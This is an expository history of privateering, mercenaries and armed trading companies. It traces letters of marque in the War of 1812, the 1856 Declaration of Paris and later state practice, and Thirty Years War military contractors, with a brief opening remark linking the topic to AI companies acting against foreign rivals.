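# How States Came to Monopolize Force Across Borders and Abolished Privateering

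## Private force across borders before 1856

For several centuries before 1856, both governments and private people waged war. Investors armed ships and sent them out to capture enemy merchant ships, soldiers sold their service to foreign rulers, and trading companies in Asia and North America kept their own armies. Most of them acted with a ruler's permission. Between the late eighteenth and the early twentieth century, states ended these practices or absorbed them into their own forces. In 1856 the Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, the licensed capture of enemy ships by private ones, among the states that joined it. Scholars disagree about why states made these changes. The history also bears on the recent question of whether an AI company would reverse this outcome if it used its systems to disable rival projects in other countries without any state's authority.

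External violence means force that people of one state use against people, property or territory outside it. The state monopoly on external violence is the rule that only states may authorize such force and that each state is responsible for force launched from its territory.

### Privateers, pirates, mercenaries and companies

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship with a government license to capture enemy vessels in wartime. The license, called a letter of marque, made the captures lawful, and the owners and crew kept a share of the proceeds from the captured ships and cargoes. In *'True, Publick and Notorious'*, a history of privateering in the War of 1812 between the United States and Britain, Kert (2021) distinguishes captains who carried a letter of marque on an ordinary trading voyage, with a few extra guns and a crew on wages, from captains who gave up trade and cruised with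 a large crew working for shares of the plunder.

Pirates, unlike privateers, robbed at sea without a government's commission. By law, a captured privateersman could hope for treatment as a prisoner of war, while a pirate was an enemy of all mankind and would probably hang. Privateers valued this protection, and Kert reports that they carried many copies of their commissions so that they could leave one aboard every ship they took. In practice the difference was smaller. Britain extended the courtesies of war only to privateers with fourteen guns or more, which excluded about 90 percent of the American ones. Privateers and pirates also often drew on the same men. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, describes a single pool of sailors who moved between merchant ships, navies, privateers and pirate crews and did much the same work on each.

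A mercenary is a soldier who fights for pay for a foreign state (the modern legal definition is narrower). Mercenaries were a large part of the old European armies. Foreigners made up 66 percent of Prussia's army in 1743 and 54 percent of Britain's in 1701, according to figures that the blog Posthegemony takes from the political scientist Janice Thomson. Her *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) is the usual starting point for studying private force across borders.

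A chartered company was a trading firm to which a ruler had given powers that now belong to governments. The English and Dutch East India Companies and the Hudson's Bay Company held monopolies on trade with a region. According to Thomson, such companies could generally also raise armies and navies, build forts, make treaties, wage war, govern their fellow nationals abroad and coin money. The Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties*, a review of Thomson's book, mentions companies that fought the states that had chartered them.

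### Why Weber's monopoly stops at the border

The best-known definition of the state comes from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture the German sociologist Max Weber gave in 1919. He defined the state as the body of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Under this definition, other people and institutions may use force only so far as the state permits, because the state is the only source of the right to use it.

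Weber himself drew attention to "territory" as one of the marks of a state. He contrasted the state with a past in which all kinds of bodies, beginning with the kin group, routinely used force, and he was concerned with who may use it among people living under one government. His definition does not cover what those people do to foreigners overseas. A king who had disarmed every baron in his realm could license his merchants to seize ships off the coast of Brazil and still meet the definition in full. Britain was close to that position in 1812, when its barons had long since lost their private armies but it still licensed privateers out of Nova Scotia.

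The external monopoly needs its own history, which Thomson set out to write. Her question, as Posthegemony quotes it, was "How did the state achieve a monopoly on violence beyond its borders". According to Mabee, she answered that states monopolized the authority to use force abroad and accepted responsibility for violence that came from their territory.

If Weber's formula is extended to the sea, privateers comply with it, because they use force only as far as a state permits. A state can therefore monopolize the authorization of force while many private warships operate. When governments abolished privateering, they gave up their own power to license it rather than suppressing a rival.

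### Thomson's three questions

Thomson classified arrangements like these by asking three questions about any use of force: who owns the ships, weapons and labor, who has the authority to decide on its use, and whether it is deployed on the orders of someone in authority or because someone pays for it on a market. Each question can have a state or a private answer, and the answers need not match. For the actors above, with a state navy for comparison, the answers are roughly as follows.

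| Actor | Who owns the means? | Who decides on its use? | Authority or market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State navy | The state | The state | Authority |
| Privateer | Private investors | The state chooses the enemy; owners and captain choose the targets | Mostly market: prize money draws the ships out |
| Mercenary troops | The soldier, or the officer or prince who hires out the regiment | The ruler who pays | Market |
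| Chartered company | Shareholders | The company, within its charter | Mixed: a ruler grants the monopoly, the company spends on force for commercial ends |
| Pirate | The crew | The crew | Neither order nor contract; the crew goes where the plunder is |

Mabee thinks the whole scheme projects modern categories onto people who did not have them. Seventeenth-century rulers treated their states much like family estates, merchants were close to the governing elite, and nobody could have clearly separated the king's policy from his business. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether a privateer went out by authority or by the market, because the answer is both. He also objects to calling pirates and privateers "non-state", arguing that they were part of how states exercised power until their usefulness declined.

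The objection is reasonable for the period Mabee studies, roughly 1650 to 1750, and for the chartered companies, where a question such as "was this the company's war or the crown's?" may have had no answer at the time. It is weaker for the United States in 1812. By then Congress had set out in a statute what the owners, the President and the courts could do, so Thomson's three questions have fairly clear answers. Private and naval service still overlapped, though. According to the *Comet* entry in the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships, that Baltimore privateer spent April to September 1813 on loan to the Navy as a scout, with her captain still in command under a naval rank, and then went back to raiding.

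### A privateering voyage, step by step

Pride of Baltimore (2017), a heritage organization, describes how investors bought shares in a voyage to pay for the ship, her outfit, the government bond and various fees. One group of promoters opened a subscription paper at the Merchants' Coffee House to raise $20,000. Careful investors took small stakes in several ships. The investors chose a captain for his record and reputation, and he recruited the crew. Each man signed articles of agreement that set his position and terms.

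The owners next needed a commission, which they could get only in wartime. Congress declared war on June 18, 1812, and the declaration empowered the President to issue letters of marque. Eight days later Congress passed the *Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, which required applicants to file a signed statement giving the ship's name, tonnage and armament, the name and home of every owner, and the size of the crew. Customs officers in the ports issued the commissions on behalf of the Secretary of State. In *American Letter of Marque, 1812*, Madison licensed the *Prince de Neufchatel*, a brig of 319 tons, and named her three owners. A commission covered a single cruise of three to six months against one specified enemy. Kert notes that the owners needed a new one if they changed the captain, the ship's name or her rig. The President could revoke a commission at will.

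Before receiving a commission, the owners and captain had to give bond, a promise to pay the government a fixed sum if the bond's conditions were broken. Congress set the sum at $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men, and required at least two solvent guarantors with no stake in the vessel. The conditions were that everyone on board would obey American law, American treaties and the President's instructions, that they would pay for any damage done in breach of them, and that they would return the commission on demand. Because the guarantors could lose money on the voyage but had no share in its prizes, they had good reason to ask who the captain was.

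The government required privateers to follow instructions as well as post a bond. In *Instructions For the Private Armed Vessels of the United States*, Secretary of State Monroe told captains to stay three miles off the coast of any country at peace with both sides, to trouble neutral ships as little as possible while checking their neutrality, and to treat enemy crews with justice and humanity. These instructions had legal force. In *The Thomas Gibbons* (1814), a dispute over a capture by the privateer *Atas*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed unanimously that Congress had given the President full authority to issue such instructions to privateers.

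Privateers looked for well-laden merchantmen smaller and weaker than themselves and tried to take them by threat rather than battle. Cannon fire damaged the cargo, lowered the price of the captured ship, and meant repairs and lost sailing time for the captor. After a capture, the captain put a crew of four or five men aboard the captured ship, called a prize, to sail her home. Congress forbade captors to open or dispose of the cargo ("breaking bulk") until they had brought the ship into an American or friendly port and a court had ruled on the capture.

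Taking a captured ship across an ocean was expensive and often failed, so captors and merchant captains sometimes agreed on a cheaper alternative. *Efficient Plunder*, an economic study of raiding at sea in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, describes a system of ransom and parole in which the merchant captain bought his ship's freedom by contract. The two parties could then split much of the wealth that a fight and a recapture would have destroyed.

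The prize court decided whether the captor had lawfully taken a ship and could sell her. In Kert's account, the privateer's owners filed a libel, a document stating that a war existed, that they held a genuine commission and that the prize belonged to the enemy. The case was against the ship, not her owner, who was usually on another continent. A judge sat without a jury and worked from the ship's own papers and her crew's sworn answers to a standard list of questions. That is why Monroe told captains to send in the master and every bill of lading untouched. A simple case took three or four weeks from arrival to judgment, which was quick for the time, and speed suited everyone because cargoes such as sugar could spoil. If the judge found for the captor, he condemned the ship, which transferred the title. If he found against the captor, he could order the ship's return, and if the captor had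 lacked probable cause, he could add damages, for which the privateer's owners, her commander and the privateer herself were all liable.

After condemnation, a federal marshal sold the ship and cargo at public auction. A supplementary act of January 1813 gave him sixty days to do so. Court costs and the usual import duties came out of the proceeds. Two percent of the remainder went into a fund for wounded privateersmen and for the widows and orphans of the dead. According to Kert, a captain's widow typically received a pension of $10 to $12 a month. The rest was divided among the owners, officers and crew as they had agreed in writing. If they had no agreement, the law gave half to the owners and half to the officers and crew.

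### The *Comet* and the arithmetic of 1812

The number of privateers that went through this process in the War of 1812 depends on whether one counts ships or commissions. *Bring Back the Privateers* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, gives roughly 500 privateers, and the American Battlefield Trust's *The Militia of the Sea* gives over 525. Kert, who has worked through the commissions, finds more than 600 ships holding at least 1,172 letters of marque, since successful ships came back for new ones. Her count looks like the best, and about 500 is low even for ships alone.

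The *Comet*, a Baltimore schooner of 187 tons, was one of the first privateers to sail. Her captain, Thomas Boyle, took command on July 11, 1812, with a crew of 110, according to Pride of Baltimore's *Thomas Boyle and Comet* (2017). The naval dictionary gives 120 men, but either figure is under the limit of 150, so her bond would have been $5,000. She left port on July 12 and took her first prize, the 400-ton *Henry*, two weeks later, as the Cato Institute paper *Privateers* recounts. She took 36 prizes over the war, which made her unusually successful, but her second cruise shows how little a capture was worth until it reached a harbor. Between November 1812 and March 1813 Boyle sailed to Brazil and the West Indies, fought a Portuguese warship that was escorting English merchantmen, and took five prizes. None of them reached port, and the cruise was a total loss.

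Kert thinks that about one prize in three reached port. Lloyd's underwriters told the House of Commons in December 1814 that the Americans had taken 1,175 British vessels and lost or released 373 of them. Those figures alone suggest better odds, but captors also burned or ransomed many ships that they could not hope to bring home. If each prize had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching port, about one in eight captains who took five prizes would get none of them in, so Boyle was unlucky but not extremely so.

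Consider the finances of a privateering schooner the size of the *Comet*, with Boyle's crew of 110. Bainbridge, in *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations*, puts the cost of outfitting a dedicated privateer at around $40,000. According to the American Battlefield Trust, the government took 30 to 40 percent of a prize, so this example assumes 35 percent for all duties and costs together. The 2 percent fund and the even split come from the statute. The sale price of $60,000 for each prize with her cargo is invented for illustration.

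| Prizes that reach port | Auction proceeds | Left after 35% duties and costs | Left after 2% fund | Owners' half | Owners' gain or loss on $40,000 | Average per crew member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | –$40,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $60,000 | $39,000 | $38,220 | $19,110 | –$20,890 | $174 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $78,000 | $76,440 | $38,220 | –$1,780 | $347 |
| 3 | $180,000 | $117,000 | $114,660 | $57,330 | +$17,330 | $521 |

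If one captured ship in three reaches port, the owners need about six captures to bring in two prizes. On these numbers, two prizes don't quite recover their money, though they can send the schooner out again if she survives. A third prize makes the voyage profitable. Real prizes varied widely in value, and a single rich one could change the result of a voyage. According to Tabarrok's *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers*, the captain of the *Hopewell*, a 346-ton ship out of Surinam with sugar, coffee and cotton in August 1812, expected his cargo to bring £40,000 in London.

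The historical record is consistent with the table's more pessimistic rows. Bainbridge cites an estimate that 73 percent of the privateers commissioned in 1812 made no profit, and Albert Gallatin, then Treasury Secretary, compared the business to a lottery. Kert finds that only 27 percent of American privateers made more than one cruise. The two percentages add up to exactly 100. This may be chance, or someone may have counted every ship that made only one cruise as unprofitable, so it is safer not to treat the figures as independent evidence.

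Odds like these were a problem for a government that wanted privateers at sea, and in 1814 New York tried to fix it. Its Act to Encourage Privateering Associations, the second general incorporation statute in the country, let investors form a privateering company instead of a partnership. In a partnership, any partner could commit the whole venture, a partner's death could dissolve it, and each partner was personally liable for all its debts. In a company, a board made the decisions, the capital remained committed while the ship was away, and investors could transfer their shares and risked only their stake (or, as courts later read the statute, up to twice that). Bainbridge calls the act industrial policy for national defense. It also conflicted with the aims of the federal rules, though he does not press the point. Congress had made owners liable in damages for unjust captures, but if the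 owner was a limited-liability company, a neutral merchant with a good claim might recover little beyond the value of the ship and the bond.

### What governments gained and what they feared

Privateering appealed to governments with few warships. The United States entered the War of 1812 with a handful of frigates, and within months private investors had put more than two hundred armed ships to sea at almost no public cost. Privateers may or may not have done as much damage as a navy would have done for the same money, but the government gained in several ways. Enemy insurance rates rose, British warships had to leave blockade duty to guard convoys, and the Treasury collected duties on the prizes. Every captain also had to keep and swear to a journal, which provided free intelligence because Congress wanted it to include whatever he learned about the strength, position and intentions of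 enemy fleets.

Governments had to pay privateers extra to fight. A profit-seeking captain had no reason to attack a warship, or to feed prisoners on the way home when he could put them ashore. Congress paid separate bounties of $20 for each person aboard an enemy armed ship destroyed by a privateer of equal or inferior force and, from August 1813, $25 for each prisoner brought in. Kert judges that privateers put profit first and that any overlap with national objectives was mostly luck, and the bounties suggest that Congress recognized the problem.

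Governments worried about several abuses. A privateer might seize a neutral's ship and drag his own country into a quarrel, loot a cargo at sea before anyone could judge whose it was, or mistreat prisoners. He might also use his commission as cover for smuggling. This was tempting because Congress had banned British goods but made an exception for captured ones, so a merchant could arrange with a friend on the other side to have his imports "captured". Breaking the rules put the bond at risk, a smuggler forfeited his commission, and a captain who falsified his journal owed $1,000, half of it to whoever informed on him.

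Of all these devices, the court probably restrained captains the most. A captain could not lawfully sell a ship that no court had condemned, so even a greedy one had a reason to come home, keep the papers in order and leave the cargo alone. The bond was a weaker restraint, because five thousand dollars was little compared with the value of a cargo like the *Hopewell*'s, and a captain who meant to steal one could have treated the bond as a cost of business.

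The prize court belonged to the captor's government, and Kert says that the process tended to favor the captor. Most of the appeals came from Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish claimants, whose countries were nominally neutral. The court also could not detect a staged capture if both sides told the same story. In New Brunswick, on the British side, spurious commissions and prearranged captures became so common that the lieutenant governor stopped issuing letters of marque early in 1813. All these controls depended on ships expecting to return to port under a valid commission. When a war ended, the commissions lapsed but the ships, guns and unemployed crews remained, and Thomson emphasizes how many of those crews went on raiding without commissions.

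## The 1856 Declaration of Paris and whether states obeyed it

Each country's prize courts applied its own view of what a captor could take, and these views conflicted. Britain had traditionally seized enemy goods from neutral ships, while France had seized neutral goods from enemy ships. When the two became allies against Russia in the Crimean War (1853–1856), they needed a common rule. According to Crawford, a historian at the U.S. Naval History and Heritage Command, each gave up its own kind of seizure for the length of the war, and both announced that they would not commission privateers. On April 16, 1856, the diplomats who had signed the peace treaty about two weeks earlier made these temporary promises permanent in the Declaration of Paris.

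### The four rules

The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, has a preamble, four one-sentence rules and a few closing paragraphs. The first rule reads, "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The word "remains" probably refers to the wartime promise of 1854. The rule obliges governments that join to issue no letters of marque. It did not create a new crime for which any country could try a privateer captain. Naval captains could still take the enemy merchant ships that privateers used to take, and their crews could still share the proceeds. The U.S. Navy paid prize money until 1899.

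Two of the other rules settle the old quarrel between British and French practice. Suppose that Britain is at war with Russia and a British warship stops a Danish ship carrying a Russian merchant's hemp. Under the Declaration, the British may not seize the hemp, because a neutral flag protects enemy goods. If a Danish merchant's hemp is aboard a Russian ship, the British may take the ship but must return the hemp. Neither protection extends to contraband, meaning arms and other supplies that help the enemy fight. The Declaration does not define contraband, so governments could argue about it in every later war. The table leaves out contraband and blockade.

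| Ship | Cargo | What a warship could take after 1856 | Earlier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Nothing | The same |
| Neutral | Enemy | Nothing | Britain took the cargo |
| Enemy | Neutral | The ship | France took the cargo as well |
| Enemy | Enemy | Ship and cargo | The same |

The last rule concerns blockades. A country that blockaded an enemy port could seize any neutral ship that tried to enter, so governments had an incentive to declare a whole coast blockaded while stationing hardly any ships there. Under the Declaration, a blockade binds neutrals only if the blockading force is "sufficient really to prevent access to the coast". No blockade stops every ship, and the Declaration sets no limit on how many may get through before the blockade is no longer binding. The United States had long argued for a workable test, that a ship trying to enter must run a realistic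 risk of capture.

### A treaty that any state could join

Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the Declaration and promised to invite all other states to join. Its final sentence makes it binding only between states that have joined, so a party and a non-party at war could still license privateers against each other.

Earlier efforts to end privateering relied on agreements between pairs of countries. In 1785 the United States and Prussia promised not to license privateers against each other. No other country accepted the American offer, and in 1797 the American government told its envoy to drop the promise when the treaty came up for renewal. Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, traces modern international law to the Declaration's method, in which a few powers draft general rules and let any other state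 join the treaty.

States could join the Declaration with little formality. Landlocked Switzerland approved it on July 16, 1856, and deposited its accession twelve days later, according to the Swiss government's text, *Déclaration concernant le droit maritime européen en temps de guerre*. The British papers *Accession of Spain to the Declaration Respecting Maritime Law Signed at Paris* (1908) show the whole procedure for a later accession. Spain's ambassador in Paris signed a one-sentence act giving his government's "entire and definitive" adhesion to the four clauses. The French foreign minister accepted it the same day on behalf of all the signatories, and the French embassy in London then sent a copy to the British foreign secretary, who acknowledged it.

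Counts of the parties vary. The Library of Congress (2020) gives 55, Crawford's figures add up to 52, and the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, in *Paris Declaration, 1856*, gives 65. The counts probably differ because many small German and Italian states joined and were soon absorbed into Germany and Italy. The treaty register in UK Parliament's *Declaration respecting Maritime Law* still lists Parma. Nearly every maritime state joined within a few years. The most important exception was the United States, which would accept only if the Declaration also stopped navies from capturing private property, a condition Britain opposed. Spain and Mexico stayed out for half a century, and China, Bolivia and Venezuela never joined.

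Governments had to accept all four rules together, so a state that wanted protection for its neutral trade had to give up privateering. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a detailed account of the diplomacy of 1861, describes a further pledge that parties would make no later agreement on neutral rights that did not rest on all four rules. However, the Declaration set up no court or penalty to enforce these terms, and Lord Malmesbury, a British statesman, reportedly considered the Declaration binding only as long as it was convenient.

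### How closed ports could stop a non-party

A state that had not joined the declaration kept its right to license privateers, but its privateers needed harbors, because a captor usually had to bring a captured ship into port before a court would condemn it as a prize. If neutral countries refused to admit captured ships, each one had to sail past enemy patrols to the captor's own coast.

In the earlier example, which used invented figures for a schooner like the *Comet*, six captures almost paid for a voyage when one prize in three reached port. If the closing of neutral ports cut the odds to one in six, the owners would lose about half their investment on the same six captures, and few investors would pay for a second voyage.

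Naval crews drew wages whether or not a prize reached harbor, so a warship could burn what it captured and keep cruising. A ban on bringing in prizes that applied equally to warships and privateers therefore hurt privateers far more. In *The Case Against Letters of Marque*, the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research group, similarly argues that if a rival persuaded other countries to close their ports today, privateers would have fewer places to deliver prizes or refit and would be easier to find.

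Lemnitzer argues that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to privateers. But its four rules do not mention ports, and no party had promised to close any. Neutral governments closed their ports by issuing separate orders in each war. Lemnitzer's argument therefore depends on the Declaration having made neutral governments more willing to issue such orders, and the American Civil War was the first large test of that.

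### The Confederate privateers and the American offer of 1861

On April 17, 1861, Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, announced that he would license privateers against Northern shipping. Neither side in the war had joined the Declaration. The United States had refused to join five years earlier, and the Confederacy was a few months old.

A week later William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, instructed American ministers in eight European capitals to offer to join after all, on the original four rules, without the American amendment. According to Crawford, Seward hoped that the signatories would treat the United States, including the seceded states, as a single party, so that the ban would cover Southern privateers too. If the plan had worked, Europe would have regarded the commissions of Davis's captains as void.

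Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, had a draft convention ready in July, and the British foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, agreed to sign. On August 19 Russell made signing conditional on his declaring in writing that Britain undertook nothing with any "bearing, direct or indirect, on the internal differences now prevailing" in America. Adams refused to go on, arguing that the Senate would have to ratify the statement if it was part of the treaty, and that it had no force if it was not.

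Russell set out his reasons on August 28. By declaring itself neutral, Britain had recognized the South as a belligerent, which could lawfully arm privateers. Washington did not recognize the South as a belligerent and could call the same men pirates. Once the United States had joined the Declaration, it might insist that Britain was bound to treat them as pirates too, and accuse Britain of bad faith when it did not. France asked for the same statement, and the negotiation ended.

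Historians have disagreed about whether Russell meant what he wrote. Henry Adams, the minister's son and secretary, argued in 1891 that Russell had deceived his father from the start, because Britain wanted to be free to seize enemy goods from neutral ships again in some future war. His brother Charles Francis at first gave the same account but decided in 1912 that he had been wrong. Russell's stated reason seems sufficient. The Declaration bound only states that had joined, the Confederacy had not joined, and Seward was trying to bind it without its consent. Henry Adams had a stronger case for a smaller complaint. In May, Britain and France had agreed to ask both American sides to accept only the rules on enemy and neutral goods, which broke their pledge to keep all four rules together.

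The Confederates were thus free to send out privateers, and did, but the business faded. Britain barred both privateers and naval raiders from bringing prizes into its ports at home or in the colonies, and other countries followed. According to Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022), this forced the privateers to work close to Confederate harbors, where they could reach a court. The Union navy was blockading those harbors. It is hard to separate the two effects, since each made the other worse: the blockade would have mattered less if a privateer could have sold her prizes in Nassau or Liverpool. The Confederate navy's own cruisers had the same trouble with prizes and dealt with it by destroying the ships they captured. (The losses led to the Alabama claims, an American demand that Britain pay for damage by cruisers built in its shipyards.)

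Both sides in the American Civil War observed more of the Declaration than they had to. The Union announced that it would respect the rules throughout the war. Congress authorized privateers in early 1863, as a threat to make Britain stop building Confederate warships, but the government never commissioned one. The Confederacy rejected the ban on privateering but accepted the other rules, and its navy secretary, Stephen Mallory, openly acknowledged that enemy goods on neutral ships were protected unless they were contraband.

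### Prussia's volunteer fleet of 1870

France and Prussia had both signed the Declaration in 1856, so their war of 1870 was the first in this series in which it bound both sides. Prussia's navy was small and France's was one of the two strongest in the world, so Prussia had the classic reason for licensing privateers.

Prussia began by going beyond its obligations. A decree dated July 18 and signed by the king and Otto von Bismarck, his prime minister, ordered the navy not to capture French merchant ships unless a neutral ship in the same position could also be seized. The decree was so surprising that an admiral asked the government in the House of Commons whether it was authentic, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. The Spectator observed on July 30 that Prussia had asked for nothing in return and thought that France would probably follow its example,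 but France attacked German trade around the world.

On July 24 Prussia decreed the creation of a Volunteer Naval Force. Lemnitzer's *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'* (2014) records a premium of between 15,000 and 50,000 thalers for each ship sunk, depending on its size. Textbooks of international law usually say that shipowners were to provide vessels and crews, and that the crews would join the navy for the war and serve under its discipline. In this account, France complained to Britain that this was privateering under another name, but the British government's lawyers thought it was different from privateering, and the force never fought.

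On Thomson's three questions, the scheme falls between a privateer and a navy. The ships were private and the premium was a market reward, but the state decided on the use of force and the crews were under naval orders. The French had a point about the premium, which let private men profit from violence just as prize money had. But Prussia had exempted French merchant ships six days earlier, so the volunteers, unlike privateers, could earn their money only by attacking warships. Britain's neutrality orders of July 1870, which the New Zealand Gazette's *War Neutrality Proclamation* reprinted for the colony, again barred the armed ships of both sides from bringing prizes into any British port. This would not have affected the volunteers, who would have had no prizes to bring in.

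The serious dispute of 1870 began when Prussia accused France's regular navy of violating maritime law. Lemnitzer calls it the first serious challenge to the Declaration by a great power, and he concludes from newly discovered letters by Bismarck that it made later reform of the rules almost impossible. The ban on privateering survived the war. The two signatories argued about how warships should treat merchant shipping, an area where the Declaration had left navies much freedom.

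### Spain and the United States in 1898

When the United States and Spain went to war in April 1898, neither had joined the Declaration of Paris. According to Wagner, the front page of the *New York Times* for April 25 carried the declaration of war and, in the next largest type, the headline "Spain to Use Privateers". European observers feared that one or both sides would use privateers and that neutral merchant ships would suffer.

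The American government announced that it would follow the Declaration for the whole war. Spain said it would follow the rules too but expressly reserved its right to issue letters of marque, though it issued none. Both governments took merchant ships into service as auxiliary cruisers, with naval officers in command.

This war is the most informative of the three because Spain had strong reasons to use privateers. It was the weaker power at sea, its enemy had a long coast and a busy trade, and no treaty barred it from using them. It had also publicly claimed the right to do so. But a Spanish privateer off New York would have had to send its prizes across the Atlantic or into Cuban ports under American blockade, so prudence alone could explain Spain's restraint. Spain gave up the right ten years later, by the act of accession described above. Mexico followed in February 1909 with an almost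 identical act, which appears in the British *Accession of Mexico to the Declaration Respecting Maritime Law Signed at Paris* (1909).

### The Hague rules of 1907

If a government could arm a merchant ship and call her a cruiser, other governments needed some way to tell her from a privateer. Delegates from forty-four countries worked on this, among much else, at the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907. Their seventh convention, on the conversion of merchant ships into warships, sets these conditions, in Crawford's summary:

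- The ship must be under the direct authority, immediate control and responsibility of the state whose flag she flies.
- A commissioned naval officer must command her.
- Her crew must be under naval discipline.
- The government must announce the change in its published list of warships.

None of these conditions concerns ownership, so a converted liner could still belong to a shipping line and be a lawful warship, provided that the navy ran her. The *Comet* would have come close to meeting that requirement during her months on loan to the U.S. Navy, and would have failed it as soon as she went back to raiding. Under the convention the state is also responsible for what the ship does, whereas in 1812 the owners, captain and guarantors paid for unjust captures with their own money.

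The delegates did not settle whether a merchant ship could convert into a warship on the high seas or only in its own country's waters, and a conference of naval powers in London in 1908 and 1909 also failed to settle it. This mattered to neutrals because a ship might leave their harbor as a merchantman and start making captures as a warship the next day. The dispute did not reopen the question of private commissions. Nearly every naval power except the United States ratified the convention, and the Institute of International Law, a body of legal scholars, wrote in a 1913 manual that "Privateering is forbidden".

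### How the United States gave up its claim

The American delegates declined to sign the convention on converted ships. Their instructions gave high priority to protecting private property from navies, and the conference had not agreed to that protection. The United States thus kept its right to commission privateers, which it had last used in the War of 1812. The Navy's code of 1900 had recognized, alongside the regular forces, the crews of "all other armed vessels cruising under lawful authority", which could include privateers. The Navy withdrew the code in 1904 for reasons unrelated to privateering.

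The American position depended on the argument that warring states should leave private ships alone. On December 7, 1941, a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy received orders to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, including against fishing boats and freighters. The United States could hardly go on demanding that others spare merchant ships while it sank them without warning. Crawford argues that this removed the reason for keeping letters of marque, although hardly anyone noticed. A 1955 U.S. Navy manual adopted the Hague definition of a warship. A Naval War College volume from the same year treated both the Declaration and the 1907 convention as established law, without mentioning that the United States had refused them.

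The formal change came with the Convention on the High Seas, a United Nations treaty of 1958. Article 8 defines a warship as one belonging to a state's naval forces, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. President Kennedy deposited the United States' ratification on April 12, 1961. Crawford reads this as implicit acceptance that privateering is illegal. The inference is reasonable, but it also depends on the view that only warships may make captures in war, because the article does not mention letters of marque. Crawford reports that nobody in the negotiations suggested that a private vessel could be a warship.

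The United States has never joined the Declaration. Lawyers came to regard its rules as general international law that applies to every state, and according to lagen.nu, the United States abides by them. But the Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. If Congress passed a statute granting them, American courts would follow it over an earlier treaty, even though the statute would break the country's international obligations. Members of Congress have recently introduced bills that would use the power.

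### Private ships under naval command

No state that had joined the Declaration sent out a privateer in any of these wars. This is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because the governments with the most to gain from privateers, the Confederacy in 1861 and Spain in 1898, had not joined. Prussia in 1870 was the only party with a strong reason to use privateers, and it looked for a substitute that it could defend as a naval force. The conduct of governments outside the Declaration is better evidence of what restrained privateering. The Confederacy tried it and could not sustain it, the Union authorized it but held back, and Spain claimed the right but did not use it. Something other than a treaty obligation was restraining them, and historians disagree about what it was.

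After 1856, states continued to attack merchant shipping and to use private ships in war. In a war plan of 1890, the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan proposed arming every American ship that was fast enough and sending them against enemy commerce, so that the enemy would scatter its fleet to hunt them. In 1914 the British Admiralty took over private passenger liners, armed them and put naval officers in command. It paid the companies for the use of the ships, but the companies had no say in where they went or what they attacked.

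## How mercenary armies and armed trading companies came under state control

Governments brought hired soldiers and the armies of trading companies under control piecemeal, through domestic statutes and buyouts, between the mid-seventeenth century and the 1920s. They never made a treaty about either that was comparable to the Declaration of Paris, which dealt only with war at sea.

### Military contractors and the first standing armies

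In the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), fought mainly in Germany, most rulers could not pay for the armies they wanted, so they hired contractors to raise them. A ruler commissioned a general, the general signed up colonels, and each colonel recruited a regiment with his own money or credit. The colonel treated the regiment as an investment and expected to recover his costs from the ruler's pay, from plunder and from "contributions", regular payments that the army demanded from nearby towns and villages by threatening to burn them down.

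The largest contractor was Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who offered in 1625 to raise an army for the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II. A Prague banker, Hans de Witte, advanced much of the money against future contributions. When the emperor dismissed Wallenstein in 1630, de Witte's credit collapsed and he killed himself. The emperor soon needed Wallenstein again and recalled him, but Wallenstein began negotiating with the enemy on his own, and in 1634 a group of officers killed him with the emperor's approval. Bernard of Saxe-Weimar, a German duke, hired out his army to France from 1635. He captured the fortress of Breisach on the Rhine and wanted to keep it for himself. When he died in 1639, the French government came to terms with his colonels and took over both the army and the fortress.

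In *The Business of War*, David Parrott argues that private military contractors were typical of their time. He shows that between about 1560 and 1660, rulers delegated recruitment, food supply, munitions, fortress building and even whole naval operations to contractors, who recovered their costs by force if necessary, sometimes on their own employer's territory. Parrott considers the fully state-run army an anomaly, a project that European governments pursued from roughly 1760 to 1960. Historians have usually treated contracting as a dead end in the development of the state army.

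David Parrott disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which holds that new weapons and tactics forced rulers to build larger armies and larger bureaucracies to run them. According to *Military Revolution and the Thirty Years War 1618–1648*, the thesis holds that this process produced a centralized state with a strong claim to the monopoly of violence within its territory. Parrott replies that rulers met the cost of longer wars by contracting out. In a 2012 Cambridge University Press interview, *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'*, he adds that merchants had far better networks than any government office for finding food and moving troops. He considers France's reluctance to let its own subjects raise armies under contract a self-inflicted mistake that weakened the country until 1660.

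Younger (2013), reviewing Parrott's book, accepts that historians have underrated the contractors but doubts that they were an alternative to the state. He argues that they fought under a ruler's authority and for the ruler's purposes, so the ruler's reach was growing no matter who owned the regiments. A ruler who gave a captain money to recruit a company was doing much the same thing whether historians later called the men mercenaries or regulars. Younger also points out that the contractors' armies, however skilled, fought for three decades without settling much, while Louis XIV's more state-directed wars extended France's frontiers. He finds it odd that Parrott hardly mentions the New Model Army, which the English Parliament raised in 1645 without a contractor general.

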